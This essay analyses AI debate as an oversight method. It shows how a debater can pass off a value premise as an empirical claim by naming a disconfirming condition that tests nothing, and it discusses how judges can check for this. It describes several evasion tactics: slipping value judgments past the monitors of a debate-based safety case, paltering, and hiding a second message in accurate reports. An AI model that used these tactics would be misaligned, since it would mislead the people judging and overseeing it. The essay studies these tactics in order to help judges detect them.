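# Disconfirming conditions that test nothing: how value premises pass as empirical claims in AI debate, and how a judge can check

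## AI debate, value premises and the question "what would prove you wrong?"

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to systems whose output humans cannot easily assess. Proponents of debate hope that a judge who could not find the right answer alone will recognise it after the two systems have attacked each other's reasoning.

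Some premises in an AI debate describe the world, and others are judgments about what is good or worth having. A judge needs to treat the two kinds differently, and a debater can gain by presenting a value judgment as a description. To tell them apart, the judge can ask the debater what observation would prove the premise wrong. How useful the reply is depends on the observation the debater names.

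### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which a judge reads the exchange and declares a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards a debater only for winning. The judge follows a plain instruction, for instance that the winner is whoever said "the most useful true thing". Neither debater has to lie, since both may give the same answer. The scheme depends on lying being harder in this game than refuting a lie, a claim that the three authors call central and leave to experiment.

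"AI safety via debate" uses the choice of a holiday as its running example. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge has then heard only a tiny part of what could be said about Alaska and Bali, but two strong opponents chose to fight over that part, so it is evidence about how the rest would have gone.

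A mathematical example shows why the narrowing matters. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge cannot count them but can test a single number. Alice must therefore also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. Irving and colleagues generalise this method to a judge limited to polynomial time, which means roughly to computations that stay manageable as the problem grows. With ideal play on both sides, that judge can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE. By assessing answers directly, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, a class that lies inside PSPACE. They offer this as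 an analogy and do not expect trained systems to achieve all of it.

OpenAI's plain-language announcement *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes debaters moving to "simpler and simpler factual disputes" until the judge can decide one directly. This requires the chain of disputes to end in something the judge can check. Argument alone can't establish how a coin landed, for example, if nobody ever shows the judge the coin. A dispute about what matters more may have no such end point. A question about primes can be split into smaller questions until one is trivial, but splitting the question of whether one good outweighs another produces two smaller comparisons of value, which the judge can't test either.

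### One policy argument, two kinds of premise

Here is an argument about a city's minimum wage, with invented figures:

- Raising the minimum wage to $20 would cost the city 2,000 jobs within three years.
- Losing 2,000 jobs is worse than leaving 60,000 low-paid workers on their present wage.
- So the city should not raise the minimum wage.

The forecast of job losses is an empirical claim, meaning a claim about how the world is, was or will be, on which observations bear. Economists can study cities that have already raised their minimum wage, and this one too if it goes ahead. The comparison of lost jobs with higher pay is a value premise, meaning a step in an argument about what is good, bad, right or worth having, which no observation alone could settle. Observations can still inform it. A study of how long people stay out of work might change a voter's view considerably, but someone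 still has to judge how much a year without work counts against another person's pay rise, because the study doesn't measure that.

The conclusion needs both the forecast and the value premise. A voter can fully accept the forecast and still favour the raise because she thinks 60,000 pay rises justify losing 2,000 jobs. Another voter may care about jobs above everything else, but this argument gives him no reason to oppose the raise if it eliminates no jobs.

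People disagree about how much of a real policy dispute comes from rival predictions and how much from basic values. The economist Milton Friedman thought that disinterested citizens differed over economic policy because of their predictions rather than their basic values, and that research could in principle eliminate those differences. The Cato Institute's *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage* revisits that view and reports that large disagreement remains half a century after empirical work on the minimum wage began to accumulate. This doesn't prove Friedman wrong, since the studies may just be hard to do well, but it does mean that a judge can't count on more evidence to end a dispute that looks factual.

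A debater who wants to win also has no reason to lay an argument out so neatly. "The raise would leave the city's workers worse off" is worded like a forecast, but it combines a prediction about jobs with a decision about how to weigh those jobs against pay. A judge who reads quickly will see only the prediction.

### What the judge does with the label

A judge can ask for the studies behind the jobs forecast and, where the evidence is technical, give weight to whoever understands it better. The purpose of debate is to make use of a debater's superior knowledge. But knowing more economics doesn't give anyone a better claim to decide whether 2,000 jobs outweigh 60,000 pay rises. That decision belongs to those with the authority to make it, here the council or the voters. A judge who mistakes the weighing for an empirical finding lets the debater make the decision without realizing it.

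This problem is hard to see in the holiday example because the judge is also the traveller. If a debater says the judge would rather be too hot than too cold, the judge knows whether that is true and has the right to decide how much it matters. Most judges of public questions have neither that knowledge nor that right.

This division of labour rests on a familiar picture of science, in which science deals in facts and values come in when people decide how to apply them. The philosopher John Dupré sketches this picture in *Fact and Value* in order to examine it. Long before anyone proposed AI debate, others tried to build an institution on it. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, discussed the "science court", in which the two sides of a controversy over technology would argue their factual disagreements before a panel of judges. His made-up example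 is the claim that five gallons of apple juice a year harm the human body. Although this claim is empirical, the juice's defenders would struggle to refute it, because it is intrinsically hard to show that an effect is absent.

### Keeping value questions out, or debating them too

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The developer trains the system through debate to make it honest and continues training it during use. One copy advises the developers, and another runs experiments in a sealed datacentre and sends back something like a research paper. The sketch covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development, and excludes those that involve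 value judgments. The developers log and monitor their exchanges with the advising copy, partly to keep the questions within scope.

The restriction is meant to limit systematic mistakes by human judges. Random mistakes should average out over the course of training, but systematic ones will not, and a debater can win by exploiting them. Buhl and colleagues expect less systematic bias on the questions they keep, and they think moral and emotional bias is probably rarer in AI research than elsewhere. Concern about systematic bias is common at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where several of them work. Its research agenda on human supervision, *Cognitive Science*, lists moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error, along with limited attention and flawed reasoning.

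The monitoring in the sketch applies to questions, but a value premise can also enter through the answer to a question that passed. One of the sample tasks is to determine which rule is "appropriate" for caching context in software that lets a model operate a computer. A debater arguing for a rule will say how much computing time it saves and how often it drops something the model needed, and measurement can settle both. The debater must also say how many such losses the saving is worth, which is a value judgement. If the debater words that judgement as a technical result, it gets past the monitoring meant to catch it. Trade-offs of this sort are mostly minor. But the advising copy also helps developers prioritise research directions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without some view of what is worth finding out.

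A filter on premises would help more than a filter on questions, and Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims on which humans are likely to be systematically wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the same institute, develops a version of this. The debater attacking an answer may overwrite the human's reply on a small fraction of queries, so an argument wins only if it survives that many errors. According to the post, however, trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet, where human error could be concentrated. Allowing for a small fraction of errors, based on ordinary questions, would then offer little protection.

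Premises labelled empirical can also be hard to judge. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point to research tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far a test result bears on how a more advanced system will behave. They add that debate may not work for such tasks, because it has no good way of combining pieces of evidence that share the same hidden errors. Buhl and colleagues had already said that the argument in their own sketch is not strong with current techniques.

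Six years before the sketch, one of its authors had hoped for more from debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) wanted AI systems to learn human values by asking people questions, so value-laden questions were central to their proposal. They held that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values when building such a system, because judging one outcome better than another draws on both. They also thought people might answer more accurately if asked which option they prefer in light of an argument, rather than simply which they prefer. In one of their examples, a well-known field experiment, employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. A judge who heard a debater argue against a candidate because of the name might recognise the argument as racist and reject it.

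Irving and Askell saw that the opposite could also happen, with a biased judge rewarding arguments that fit the bias. They guessed that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens those of judges below it, but they did not know on which side people fall. The 2018 paper had already acknowledged that a reader could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

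The exclusion in the 2025 sketch narrows the domain so that one particular safety argument is more likely to hold, but it does not withdraw the earlier hope. Both approaches need someone to recognise a value premise on sight. Buhl and colleagues need this to keep value judgments out, while Irving and Askell need it because they expect some moral disagreement to survive any amount of reflection. They propose that the system detect when a question hinges on disagreement between people, and then either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or return the matter to human deliberation. The system will do neither if everyone has mistaken the value premise for a fact.

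### The question and its price

Asking "What observation would count against this?" seems like an easy way to recognise a value premise. The observation a speaker names in reply is a disconfirming condition. A debater might say that the jobs forecast would be wrong if, three years after the raise, payrolls in the city had grown as fast as those in similar cities that did not raise the wage. But an honest debater has to admit that no observation alone would count against the view that 2,000 jobs matter more than 60,000 pay rises.

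A judge can ask "what would prove you wrong?" without knowing any economics. The question suits debate, which works by narrowing a dispute, because it asks the debater to point to something somebody could check. It also commits the debater to an answer, which seems to help judges. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which an honest player and a liar took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as judge. The honest player won 74.4% of the time when any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, and 88.9% when the liar had to name one wrong digit in advance.

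In that experiment, though, a liar's commitment counted against the liar when the pixels contradicted it. A debater can name a disconfirming condition in one sentence and usually risks nothing, because the judge rules before anyone checks whether the condition is met. Irving and Askell stress that debaters trained only to win have no reason to tell the truth apart from the judge's verdict, so such a debater will give whatever reply sounds most like a test. For example, a debater who claims that the raise would leave the city's workers worse off can promise to withdraw the claim if a full accounting of workers' welfare favours the raise. Nobody has such an accounting, and anyone producing one would first have to decide how to weigh lost jobs against higher pay, which is what the two sides were arguing about. The opposing debater may object if it has a turn left, but further argument does not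 help every judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge and appeared to lower that of another.

A disconfirming condition is idle if it puts the claim at no real risk, because nobody could make the observation, nobody will look for it, it is too vague to recognise, or it has no connection to the claim. A live condition is definite, connected to the claim and possible to observe, and somebody is likely to look for it. Both kinds can be stated in a sentence, but finding a live one takes work and could lead to the premise being refuted, so a debater with something to hide will offer an idle one.

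## Four ways to name a condition that tests nothing

In an invented debate, two debaters argue over whether the law should bar adults from using AI companions, meaning chatbots that people turn to for friendship, romance or comfort. The first debater supports the bar on the single premise that AI companions degrade human relationships. The opponent calls this an opinion. The first debater replies that it is an empirical claim, and the judge asks what observation would prove it wrong.

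A bar on adults would go well beyond the usual aims of legislation. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes US state laws that centre on disclosure, safeguards for minors and procedures for users in crisis. New York went further in October 2026, but *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the state's list of prohibited features applies when a chatbot talks to someone under 18. Anyone who wants to restrict adults needs a reason to override their choices, and a finding of harm will persuade more people than a view about what friendship ought to be.

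### The judgment inside "degrade"

Suppose a man used to spend most evenings on the phone to an old friend and now spends them talking to an AI companion. He is no lonelier than before, and neither is the friend, who has found other company. Some people will say the companion has degraded the friendship, because they think replacing a friend with a machine is a loss in itself. Others will say that two adults have changed how they spend their evenings. Both groups could read the same phone records and well-being surveys and still disagree, because they differ about what a friendship is worth.

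Some researchers think such a loss matters in itself. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists "diminished quality of human relationships" among the harms it treats as mostly intrinsic or otherwise fundamental. It defines this harm as a decline in the depth, mutuality or meaningfulness of a person's bonds with other people. Reduced emotional well-being is a separate item on the list, so on this account a relationship can get worse even if nobody feels worse. That position is reasonable, but a survey of loneliness can't establish it.

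"Degrade" also covers things anyone can observe, such as how often friends meet or quarrel, which makes the word useful to the debater. The opponent might cite the experiments reviewed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did. The debater can answer that the premise was never about loneliness. If the opponent then objects that the premise is a value judgment, the debater can return to meetings and quarrels.

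### Four answers to the judge

The debater could give the judge any of these replies:

- "I would withdraw the premise if an identical society without AI companions, followed for three generations, had relationships no better than ours."
- "I would withdraw it if a thirty-year randomised trial found no harm to users' relationships."
- "I would withdraw it if relationships were flourishing."
- "I would withdraw it if sales of companion apps fell by half."

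All four are idle conditions, but they fail for different reasons.

Nobody can observe the identical society, because it doesn't exist and nobody can make one. Two real countries would be a poor substitute, because they would differ in wealth, religion, housing and much else, and the debater could blame any awkward result on those differences. Following three generations would also take most of a century. Nobody could make the observation even if the debater said exactly how to measure a relationship and a government offered unlimited money.

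Researchers could in principle run the thirty-year trial, assigning people at random to use a companion or go without. But somebody would have to fund it, and half the participants would have to avoid companions for much of their adult lives. Actual trials are far shorter. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Models adjusted to seek a relationship produced more attachment, and the month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a three-week trial. Keeping in touch with participants is hard even in a survey. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the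 companion service Character.AI, and 439 remained about a year later. In the invented debate, no sponsor has come forward for the thirty-year trial and the judge has to rule this month, so the debater is as safe as if the trial were impossible.

A debater who offers the condition "if relationships were flourishing" hasn't said what flourishing is, so the condition only sounds observable. If a survey found that companion users report more friends than other people do but see each of them less often, the debater could say that this isn't flourishing, and nothing in the reply would rule that out. To decide whether relationships are flourishing, the judge would need a view about what makes a friendship good, and "degrade" already assumes such a view. The condition also leaves out the relevant comparison, since relationships could be flourishing and still be worse than they would have been without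 companions. Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with a published questionnaire, the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, and the debater could have named a score on it. How to fix vagueness, and how to test whether an observation is feasible and likely to be made, are covered later.

The sales figure is definite, and an analyst could probably find it in an afternoon, but it has nothing to do with the premise. Sales might halve because the apps raised their prices, while the remaining users neglected their friends as much as ever. Sales might also double with no effect on anyone's friendships. People can use AI for company without buying a companion app, so sales could fall while the practice spread. A third of the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Most had used general-purpose systems such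 as ChatGPT (68%), and few had used a product designed for companionship (5%).

A judge may miss such a mismatch. *The Artful Dodger*, by Rogers and Norton, reports four studies of speakers who avoid a question by answering a different one. Listeners sometimes missed the switch when the two questions were similar. Rogers and Norton suggest that listeners are usually busy forming an opinion of the speaker and aren't checking whether the answer fits. Listeners preferred a speaker who fluently answered a similar question to one who haltingly answered the question asked. They were better at catching the dodge when the question stayed in view during the answer. A judge reading a transcript has the question in view, which should help, but may still miss the mismatch because a sales figure for companion apps is on the same topic as the premise and looks like hard data.

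### A narrower claim with a live condition

The debater could have claimed only that using an AI companion reduces the time adults spend with other people. It could then have told the judge that this claim is wrong if, after twelve months, randomly assigned users spend as many hours with other people as non-users do.

This condition does test the claim, because participants can record their hours and the claim predicts a difference between the groups. Random assignment makes it hard to explain that difference by the tendency of people with few friends to choose companions. Zhang and colleagues have already collected similar data by following companion users for about a year and asking how much time they spent with other people in person. Heavier users spent less time with others. But nobody assigned those people to use Character.AI, so the companion may have displaced human company or filled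 a gap that was already there.

In a related experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users were randomly assigned to be blocked from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and reported more in-person contact. The average difference in time spent socialising could have been due to chance, although it widened over the two weeks. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the results apply more to assistants than to companions. A year-long trial of companions could combine random assignment with the longer follow-up used by Zhang and colleagues, and a legislature willing to wait could have the result before it voted.

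The evidence so far leans towards the narrower claim, and an honest debater might do quite well with it but would then have proved little. Suppose the trial finds that users spend three fewer hours a week with other people. Somebody still has to judge whether this is bad for them, because some of those hours may have been spent with unkind relatives, and some users may simply like the change. If the loss is a harm, somebody also has to judge whether it is serious enough to stop adults from choosing it. The word "degrade" had concealed these value premises, and the opponent can now argue about them openly.

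If the trial instead finds no gap, that counts against the narrower claim. But a person who thinks that confiding in a machine degrades friendship can still think so, because their objection wasn't about hours. The original premise included something that the trial doesn't measure.

### Why the tactic pays

A disconfirming condition that tests nothing makes a value premise look like a factual claim, so the judge defers to the debater's knowledge and any filter on value judgments misses the premise. The opponent also goes looking for studies, when it might have been better to ask what is wrong with an adult preferring the company of a machine.

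The debater's expected loss is the damage a refutation would do multiplied by the chance that one arrives before the judge rules. For the identical society, that chance is zero. Naming app sales carries a slight risk, since sales sometimes collapse. But the risk doesn't depend on whether the premise is true, and the debater can set a threshold that sales are unlikely to cross.

Economists have studied a similar bargain, in which an expert who knows nothing can find it worthwhile to make a claim that really could be refuted. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) describe a tester who wants to know the colours of the balls in an urn and will pay an expert who has looked inside. To deter frauds, she insists on an answer that evidence could refute, so the expert must declare at least one colour impossible. He receives a reward *u* and pays a penalty *d* if the ball she draws is a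 colour he ruled out.

Suppose there are *n* possible colours and the expert has never seen the urn. He can pick one colour at random and rule it out. Whatever the urn contains, he will be wrong with probability 1/*n*, so his expected payoff is *u* − *d*/*n*. With ten colours and a penalty nine times the reward, he still comes out ahead. A penalty high enough to make him turn the offer down would also deter an honest expert who knows that all ten colours are equally common, because that expert faces the same odds.

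Olszewski and Sandroni then prove a much more general result. Even if the tester can collect data forever and set the penalty as high as she likes, an ignorant expert can choose at random among falsifiable theories in a way that his theory will very probably survive, whatever the data. So the tester can't separate informed experts from ignorant ones by demanding a falsifiable theory.

Olszewski and Sandroni construct a different contract, with its own method of refuting theories, that an ignorant expert would decline. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that falsifiability does expose worthless theories if the informed expert can gather more information. Both remedies rely on payments that depend on later data, but a judge has usually declared the winner of a debate before any data arrive. The comparison has limits, since the expert with the urn is hiding ignorance and the debater with the companions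 is hiding a value judgment. But the tester in these models has far more power than a judge, and demanding a falsifiable answer is still not enough for her to expose an ignorant expert.

The debater doesn't have to lie either. In each of the four replies, the debater promises to withdraw the premise if something happens, and might keep that promise. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of how language models disregard the truth, names two closely related tactics. "Paltering" is using literally true statements to mislead, and "weasel words" are vague qualifiers that let a speaker avoid saying anything firm. A check for false statements will miss an idle condition whenever the promise is sincere. The detector in *Telling FIBS* (2026), for instance, looks for statements that a model believes to be false, and the paper's stated scope excludes "misleading but true statements".

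### Accurate reports that carry a second message

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can keep its reports accurate enough to pass inspection and still use them to convey something else. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater can show that it is, and can choose its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

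Their mathematical model has a debater, a cross-examiner and a verifier with little computing power. The debater claims that a long computation ends in "yes" with a probability of at least two-thirds. Some steps may consult human judgment, so their results can vary. At each step the debater reports the probability that the next bit will be a 1. The cross-examiner makes its own estimate and either accepts the report or challenges it. A challenge ends the debate. The verifier then samples the disputed step many times, and the debater wins if the report was close enough and loses otherwise. If there is no challenge, the last bit of the computation decides who wins.

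Now give the debater a hidden hypothesis, something that is either true or false and that the verifier doesn't need to know. The debater shifts every report by a small amount Δ, upwards if the hypothesis is true and downwards if it is false. Holland and colleagues prove two things about this strategy:

- **The verdict barely changes.** If Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation itself says "yes". Here *d* is a number of at least 150, and it is larger when small errors in the steps can do more to change the final answer.
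- **The information adds up.** Over *T* steps, the verifier's record reveals an amount of information about the hypothesis at least proportional to *h* × min(1, Δ²*T*), where *h* is the initial uncertainty about the hypothesis, measured in bits. For a fixed shift, twice as many steps give twice the guaranteed disclosure, until the bound levels off at a fixed share of *h*.

With *d* at 150, the largest shift the first result allows is about 0.04 of a percentage point, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. A computation can easily have that many steps, but a debate in ordinary language has perhaps a few dozen turns.

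A smaller example in the same paper is closer to what happens in an argument. The task is to find any marked entry in a list, and three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half of it. A random search always returns a correct entry, and three times out of four that entry comes from the fuller half. The answer therefore gives some information about where the marked entries are, which the task didn't ask for. A debater can use this to send a message by deliberately searching one half more than the other, while still returning only correct entries.

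Holland and colleagues measure how much a reader could learn about the hidden hypothesis from the record. They don't show that accurate reports deceive judges, since they don't establish that the verifier notices the message or draws a false conclusion from it, and the suggestion about the bridge's maintenance might well be true. Their results apply to idle conditions because many statements will pass an accuracy check, and a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. The debater in the companions case could truthfully offer either the twelve-month trial or the identical society, and it offers the one that can't hurt its case.

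Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which lets the cross-examiner challenge a persistent lean across a run of recent steps even when no single report is far enough off to justify a challenge. When the debater's claim is true, a debater that doesn't shift its reports still wins at least three times in five, while one that consistently shifts them wins at most once in 150. The run has to be long, about 256 steps for a shift at the edge of what the first result allows, and checking it takes the verifier more work. I doubt this would do much about idle conditions, since a debater needs to name only one and a single sentence leaves no pattern to detect.

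### Idle conditions in good faith

People also name conditions that test nothing without meaning to mislead anyone. Knox and colleagues define harm partly by comparison with "a world without the AI companion", which nobody can observe. They aren't avoiding a test, and they suggest randomised trials for the causal links they propose. They also have a decent reason to want a comparison with an otherwise identical society that has no AI companions. If most of a woman's friends start using companions, her friendships may suffer even if she has never used one, and a trial that assigns individuals at random could miss that effect. Similarly, someone who fears slow damage will naturally ask for thirty years of data.

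An AI debater may also be wrong about what would change its answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) describes tests in which a language model answers a question and then rewrites it so that its answer would change. The rewritten question often didn't produce the answer the model was aiming for. One model had to alter a word problem about jelly beans and brownies so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to its new version was 22, and the model answered 26 when given that version to solve. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also reports that such self-explanations are unreliable. The models in both papers were not debating an opponent and had no value judgment to hide.

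## The view that an observation possible in principle is enough

In the companions debate, one debater offered to withdraw the premise after three generations in an identical society, an observation that nobody could ever make. Such a condition is acceptable on the most permissive view, which holds that a claim is factual if somebody can say what observation would bear on it, even if nobody can make that observation. Philosophers developed this view for good reasons that have nothing to do with evasive debaters.

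### Mountains on the far side of the moon

In *Language, Truth, and Logic*, first published in 1936, Ayer (1952) held that a sentence is factual for a given person only if that person knows what observations would lead them to accept or reject it. By this rule, a sentence that fits every possible future experience equally well is either true by definition or only looks like a statement.

Ayer then distinguished knowing what observation would test a claim from being able to make that observation. His example was the claim that there are mountains on the farther side of the moon. The moon always keeps the same face towards the earth, and no rocket of his day could take him to the other side. But he knew what he would look for if he got there, and for Ayer that made the claim factual. He contrasted it with the philosopher F. H. Bradley's statement that "the Absolute" enters into evolution and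 progress but is itself incapable of them. Nobody can conceive of an observation that would show whether the Absolute had done so.

The Soviet spacecraft Luna 3 took the first picture of the far side of the Moon on 7 October 1959, from about 63,500 kilometres away. According to NASA's *First Close-up of the Far Side of Moon* (2018), it returned 29 noisy photographs covering 70% of the previously unseen surface. Ayer's sentence meant the same in 1959 as it had in 1936, and it would be odd to say it became a factual claim only when Luna 3 took the picture.

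Ayer also required only that experience could make a statement probable, because he thought many ordinary statements could never be proved. "Arsenic is poisonous" covers an unlimited number of cases, so no series of observations can establish it with certainty, and statements about the remote past can never be more than highly probable. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of lecture notes, explains that his attempts to turn this requirement into a formal definition failed because each version admitted every sentence. The point about the moon doesn't depend on those definitions.

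Moritz Schlick, who founded the Vienna Circle of philosophers, was even more permissive. According to the overview *Logical Positivism*, he held that only logical possibility matters, not whether a spacecraft could be built. A society identical to ours except for one product involves no contradiction, so by Schlick's standard the debater may appeal to it even if the laws of nature rule out creating such a society.

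### Popper's potential falsifiers

Karl Popper rejected the positivists' account of meaning but reached a similar conclusion about practical testing. He wanted to separate the empirical sciences from mathematics, logic and metaphysics. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science if experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this criterion, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" doesn't, because no weather could refute it.

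For Popper, unfalsifiable statements can be meaningful. That suits a judge better than Ayer's view that moral judgments only express feelings. A judge who leaves voters to weigh 2,000 jobs against 60,000 pay rises needn't think they are deliberating about nothing.

Popper meant "could refute" in a narrow sense. *Notes on Popper's Realism and The Aim Of Science* quotes a later introduction in which he calls falsifiability "a purely logical affair". A theory is falsifiable if it contradicts at least one possible observation report, which he calls a potential falsifier. The report doesn't have to be true. "This swan is black" contradicts "all swans are white" even if every swan that ever lives is white. But the event it describes must be logically possible, and so must observing it. Popper adds that a falsifiable theory may still be impossible to refute in practice.

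Popper kept the two matters apart because refutation in practice is never final. A scientist whose theory has failed a test can, without logical inconsistency, add a rescuing assumption, redefine a term or refuse to accept the result. If "falsifiable" meant "open to conclusive refutation", no theory would qualify, and the criterion would exclude physics along with metaphysics. Popper complained that an entire literature had attacked him by confusing the two senses. He also distinguished falsifiability from truth. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom turned out to be false, but it is still a scientific hypothesis.

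One of Popper's examples is close to the judge's question. Someone who has just seen a black swan insists that it can't be a swan, because swans are essentially white. For this speaker, "all swans are white" has no potential falsifier left. To prevent this move, Popper would require anyone who calls a theory empirical to describe the conditions under which they would regard it as falsified. The judge requires the same of the debater in the companions case. The debater only has to describe the conditions, not show that anyone could run the test.

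### What a stricter rule would get wrong

A judge who counted a claim as factual only if somebody could check it would mistake some factual claims for value judgments. Nobody will check whether it rained on the site of London on the day Julius Caesar died, whether a certain planet in a remote galaxy has an ocean, or whether ice will cover the earth in fifteen million years. But each of these claims is true or false regardless of what anyone values. The physicist Alvin Weinberg discussed a class of questions that are factual in form but that science cannot answer.

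The mistake would matter in a debate because the label helps determine who settles the question. Suppose a debater claims that adults a century ago spent more evenings with friends than adults do now. The surviving diaries may be too patchy for anyone to find out. If the judge called this a value premise, the judge would be inviting the legislature to settle a factual question about the past by preference. The legislature needs the best available estimate, with an honest account of how uncertain it is.

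A practical rule would also make whether a claim is factual or evaluative depend on equipment and money. The same sentence about companions would be factual for a government that could pay for a thirty-year trial and evaluative for a town council that couldn't.

These arguments seem decisive to me against using practicability to sort facts from values. They don't apply to a judge who asks for a practicable observation to find out whether the debater has risked being shown wrong. That judge can agree that the claim about the planet is factual and still give no one credit for making it.

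### An observation after death

The philosopher of religion John Hick took the permissive view nearly to its limit. In *Theology and Verification*, Hick (1960) argued that experience after death could verify Christian theism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)* explains, he answered the positivists by accepting, for the sake of argument, their requirement that a factual claim have some possible verifying experience, and then describing one for theism. He aimed to show that "God exists" is a factual claim, and left open whether it is true.

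Hick imagined two men travelling along the only road there is. One believes it leads to a Celestial City and takes the hardships as trials set by the city's king. The other thinks it leads nowhere and puts up with the hardships as they come. Both expect the same things from the next mile of road, so nothing they meet on the way settles the matter. But when they turn the last corner, it will be plain that one of them was right all along. Hick concluded that they had a real disagreement from the start.

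With most claims, the observation that could confirm them could also refute them. If someone says there is a table in the next room, going in to look will settle it either way. Hick pointed out that some claims work differently. His mathematical example was the claim that three successive sevens occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of pi. He believed that nobody had yet found them, and reasoned that further calculation might confirm the claim but could never refute it, since there are always more digits to come. (The digits now known do include three sevens in a row.)

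The claim that people survive death has the same asymmetry for another reason. Experience could confirm it, because people would one day find themselves conscious and able to remember dying, but could never refute it, because if it is false nobody will be there to notice.

Hick conceded that survival after death wouldn't by itself verify theism, because an atheist who woke in a new body might conclude only that the universe was more complicated than he had realised. So he named two further experiences that would together remove rational doubt: the fulfilment of God's purpose for human beings, as the New Testament presents it, and communion with God as revealed in Christ. Here too, the experiences could confirm theism but their absence couldn't refute it, because God's purpose might still be fulfilled later. A deadline would make refutation possible, but Hick noted that Christian teaching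 doesn't set one.

Hick can describe experiences that would lead him to accept his claim, which is roughly what Ayer's rule requires. But the claim fails Popper's test, because on Hick's own account no possible observation report contradicts it. The judge's question, "what would prove you wrong?", follows Popper's rule, so a debater who replies by describing what would prove the premise right hasn't answered it.

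Nielsen, in *Eschatological Verification* (1963), doubted that Hick had described an observation at all. To recognise an experience as the fulfilment of God's purpose, a person must already understand what it would be for a God to have made people for a purpose, which was the idea Hick was trying to connect to experience. Hick had compared the believer to a child who can talk about being grown up without knowing what it is like. Nielsen replied that the child has seen adults all its life. He argued that indirect evidence also depends on knowing what direct observation would be like. A man upstairs who hears laughter can infer that his children are playing below only because he knows what seeing them play would be like. Nielsen applied the permissive standard, which allows observations that no one could make in this life, and found that Hick hadn't met it.

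### What a judge could do with such an answer

A debater on a secular subject can give an answer with the same structure as Hick's. Asked what would prove that AI companions don't degrade relationships, the debater might say, "The harm will show itself in time." The judge does learn something from this reply, since the premise now seems to include a forecast that users will come to regret their years with a chatbot, and people can report regret. Such reports would confirm the forecast, but no amount of contentment among users would count against it, because the debater can always say that the time hasn't come yet.

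Hick's remark about deadlines suggests that a judge should ask for a test that can be done before the verdict. A survey could refute the claim "Within twenty years, most long-term users will say they regret it," so the claim is falsifiable. But the survey would come after the verdict, so its result could not make the debater lose.

The judge also shouldn't find the premise more credible because a future experience might confirm it. Hick said that the experience he described can't serve as evidence for theism now. He also allowed that it might come only to people who had already responded to God in this life, in which case it would prove nothing to anyone else, though he thought the New Testament pointed towards salvation for everyone. If a debater named a condition that only people who already accept the premise could recognise, the judge would have nothing to check.

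The permissive view is more useful when the judge takes the debater's imagined case literally. Suppose the judge grants the identical society, along with every diary, phone record and survey from both societies over three generations. People could agree about all of it and still disagree about which society had the worse relationships, as with the man who stopped phoning his friend. The debater can't blame the disagreement on missing data, since the judge has already granted all the data there could be. So "no better than ours" doesn't report an observation, and the debater has the problem Nielsen saw in Hick, because the description includes the disputed idea. If the debater says instead that people in both societies would meet equally often, that is observable, but it tests only a narrower claim about how often people meet.

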